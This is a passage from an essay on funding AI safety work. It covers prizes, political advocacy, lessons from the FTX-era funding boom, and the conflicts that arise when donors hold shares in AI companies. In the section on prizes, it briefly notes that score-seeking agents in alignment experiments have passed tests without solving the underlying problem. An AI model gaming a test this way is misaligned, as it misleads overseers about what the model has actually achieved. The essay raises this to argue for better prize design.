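Moving people out of AI companies also has a downside. If the best engineer on a company's safety team leaves to start a nonprofit, the field gains a founder, but the team closest to the most capable models gets weaker. Tailwind is too new for anyone to know what its founders will build or where they would otherwise have worked.

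### Prizes for results

A prize lets a funder offer money for a result without choosing who should produce it. The Ansari X Prize, for example, promised $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams competed and together spent more than $100 million before one won in 2004.

Prizes appeal to donors who have more money than their grantmakers can allocate. The funder has to judge only finished work, and keeps the money if nobody succeeds. In 2004, the American defence agency DARPA offered $1 million to the winner of its first desert race for driverless cars. No vehicle finished, so DARPA did not pay the prize. It doubled the prize for the next race, and five vehicles finished the following year.

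The X Prize's leverage looks less attractive in a field short of experienced people. When 26 teams compete for one prize, most of their work duplicates someone else's. This matters little to the donor, who pays only once, but it could be a bad use of the field's few senior researchers. A prize is much better if most entrants come from outside the field and would not otherwise have worked on the problem.

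A prize also needs a target that a judge can check. "Make a model honest" is too vague, but if the target is a score on a known test, entrants may look for ways to pass the test without solving the problem. Agents pursuing a score have already done this in alignment experiments. Safety prizes are therefore most promising for results such as a proof, a demonstrated flaw in a monitoring system, or a method that works on models and tests its inventor has never seen.

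New groups with no savings can't spend two years working for money they may never receive. A funder can solve this by offering small grants to promising entrants and reserving the large payment for success, though it again needs people to choose the recipients. Cheap AI agents may also help, because someone with a good idea can now run a serious experiment for thousands of dollars instead of hiring a team.

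### Work with more room

Donors can also look for work that can absorb money more easily than research, such as political advocacy. Campaigns can buy almost any amount of advertising without needing senior researchers to supervise it. Many institutional funders face legal limits on funding advocacy or worry about their reputations.

Political work on AI safety is less short of money than advocates often claim. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a surge in this spending. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how pro-safety political committees had become a major funding force. Leading the Future, the rival committee that opposes regulation, started with more than $100 million but reported no new donations in the latest quarter. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action,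 which campaigns for AI safeguards.

A group that can spend a large advertising budget does not necessarily have room for more funding. Voters may ignore the tenth advertisement, and heavy spending by people linked to one AI company could make safety look like that company's cause. Lobbying organizations and groups that ask for a halt to AI development may have more room, because the money is less likely to reach them. Anthropic's fund can't pay for lobbying or political giving. An employee who gives to a political group also loses the company's match, which for longer-serving staff can be worth three times the gift.

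American law caps direct gifts to a candidate at a few thousand dollars per donor per election, so hundreds of modest donors can together give a candidate more than one billionaire can.

Donors could also fund other causes. In July, Coefficient raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, an EA Forum post, notes that Coefficient had lowered its threshold this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. Reich suggested that donors who don't know what to do with their money should give a substantial share of it to GiveDirectly instead of leaving it in a donor-advised fund.

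That is good advice for someone who values both causes, since a cash transfer this year may do more good than a weak AI safety project. But a donor who thinks AI could kill everyone and expects good safety projects to appear in 2029 might reasonably save the money. The OpenAI Foundation has less excuse for waiting because it has several causes to choose from. In *$1 billion is not enough*, David Manheim (2026) argued that the foundation should begin spending tens of billions of dollars a year. AI safety groups could use only a small part of that now, but health programmes could use much more.

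### The boom of 2021 and 2022

The field's funding has risen suddenly before. In February 2022, the founders of the crypto exchange FTX, who were already major donors, launched the Future Fund. It gave away large sums, mostly to causes popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later convicted its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

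*The funding conversation we left unfinished* collects complaints that members of the movement made at the time. An April 2022 post, "The Vultures Are Circling", described people boasting online about pretending to care about a cause to get a grant, and chat groups that shared ways to get through selection. The post also mentioned a fellowship that offered teenagers $50,000 with no conditions. In other popular posts that spring, members worried about careless spending, its effect on people's judgement, and outright grift.

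These posts are good evidence that insiders were worried, but they don't show how much money went to waste. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of grants from the boom and checked what each one achieved. Some of the spending, such as the money for Redwood's bootcamp, had lasting value, and some paid for plans that nobody was ready to manage.

The boom was also smaller than people tend to remember. One commenter on the post estimated that the Future Fund awarded about $150–200 million, and another noted that several of the larger recipients were bioscience firms with no clear link to the movement. Coefficient committed roughly twice that estimated total to AI safety this August alone.

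The collapse also deprived groups of promised grants they had relied on, and some recipients returned money or repaid it in settlements. Kaufman told Transformer that donations of Anthropic shares would not have to be paid back even if the AI industry crashed, because the employees earned the shares honestly. A crash could still stop future grants, though, so groups should be wary of hiring based on a pledge.

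One reader proposed asking applicants to show that they had already done something useful and new on the problem. This would deter someone who had only learned the right vocabulary, and would take a grantmaker little time. It would also exclude some able people who had never had a free month to do such work, so it suits large grants better than first grants to beginners.

### Donors who own AI shares

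Donors who own Anthropic shares will have a financial interest in the company that many of their grantees study or criticise. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, expects these donors to favour groups that run safety tests, do alignment research or design practical rules for companies. It thinks groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful systems, are unlikely to get much of their money.

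Donors can cause this without intending to buy anyone's silence. Someone who joined Anthropic probably believes that a careful company should build advanced AI, and will find groups that share that belief more convincing. Groups that hope for gifts may also soften their criticism before any money arrives. This is a prediction, since most of these donors can't give yet and nobody can measure how their money has changed the field.

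Existing funders also have some ties to AI companies. Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit from it personally. But Stan argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what investors think those companies are worth, and removing personal profit doesn't change that.

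Groups handle the conflict differently. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has been even stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees.

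A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* suggested that groups disclose how much of their money comes from people with large AI holdings and cap its share of their budgets. The most sensitive groups could refuse large gifts from these donors. Other donors could give those groups longer grants, with some protection against losing a renewal for saying something unwelcome.

Such rules would leave some groups short of money even though the field as a whole is very rich. If an evaluator takes no more than a quarter of its budget from people with AI holdings, it can accept only $1 million from them for every $3 million it raises from independent donors, however much those people offer. Donors with no stake in AI companies may therefore do the most good by funding groups that must turn the new money away.
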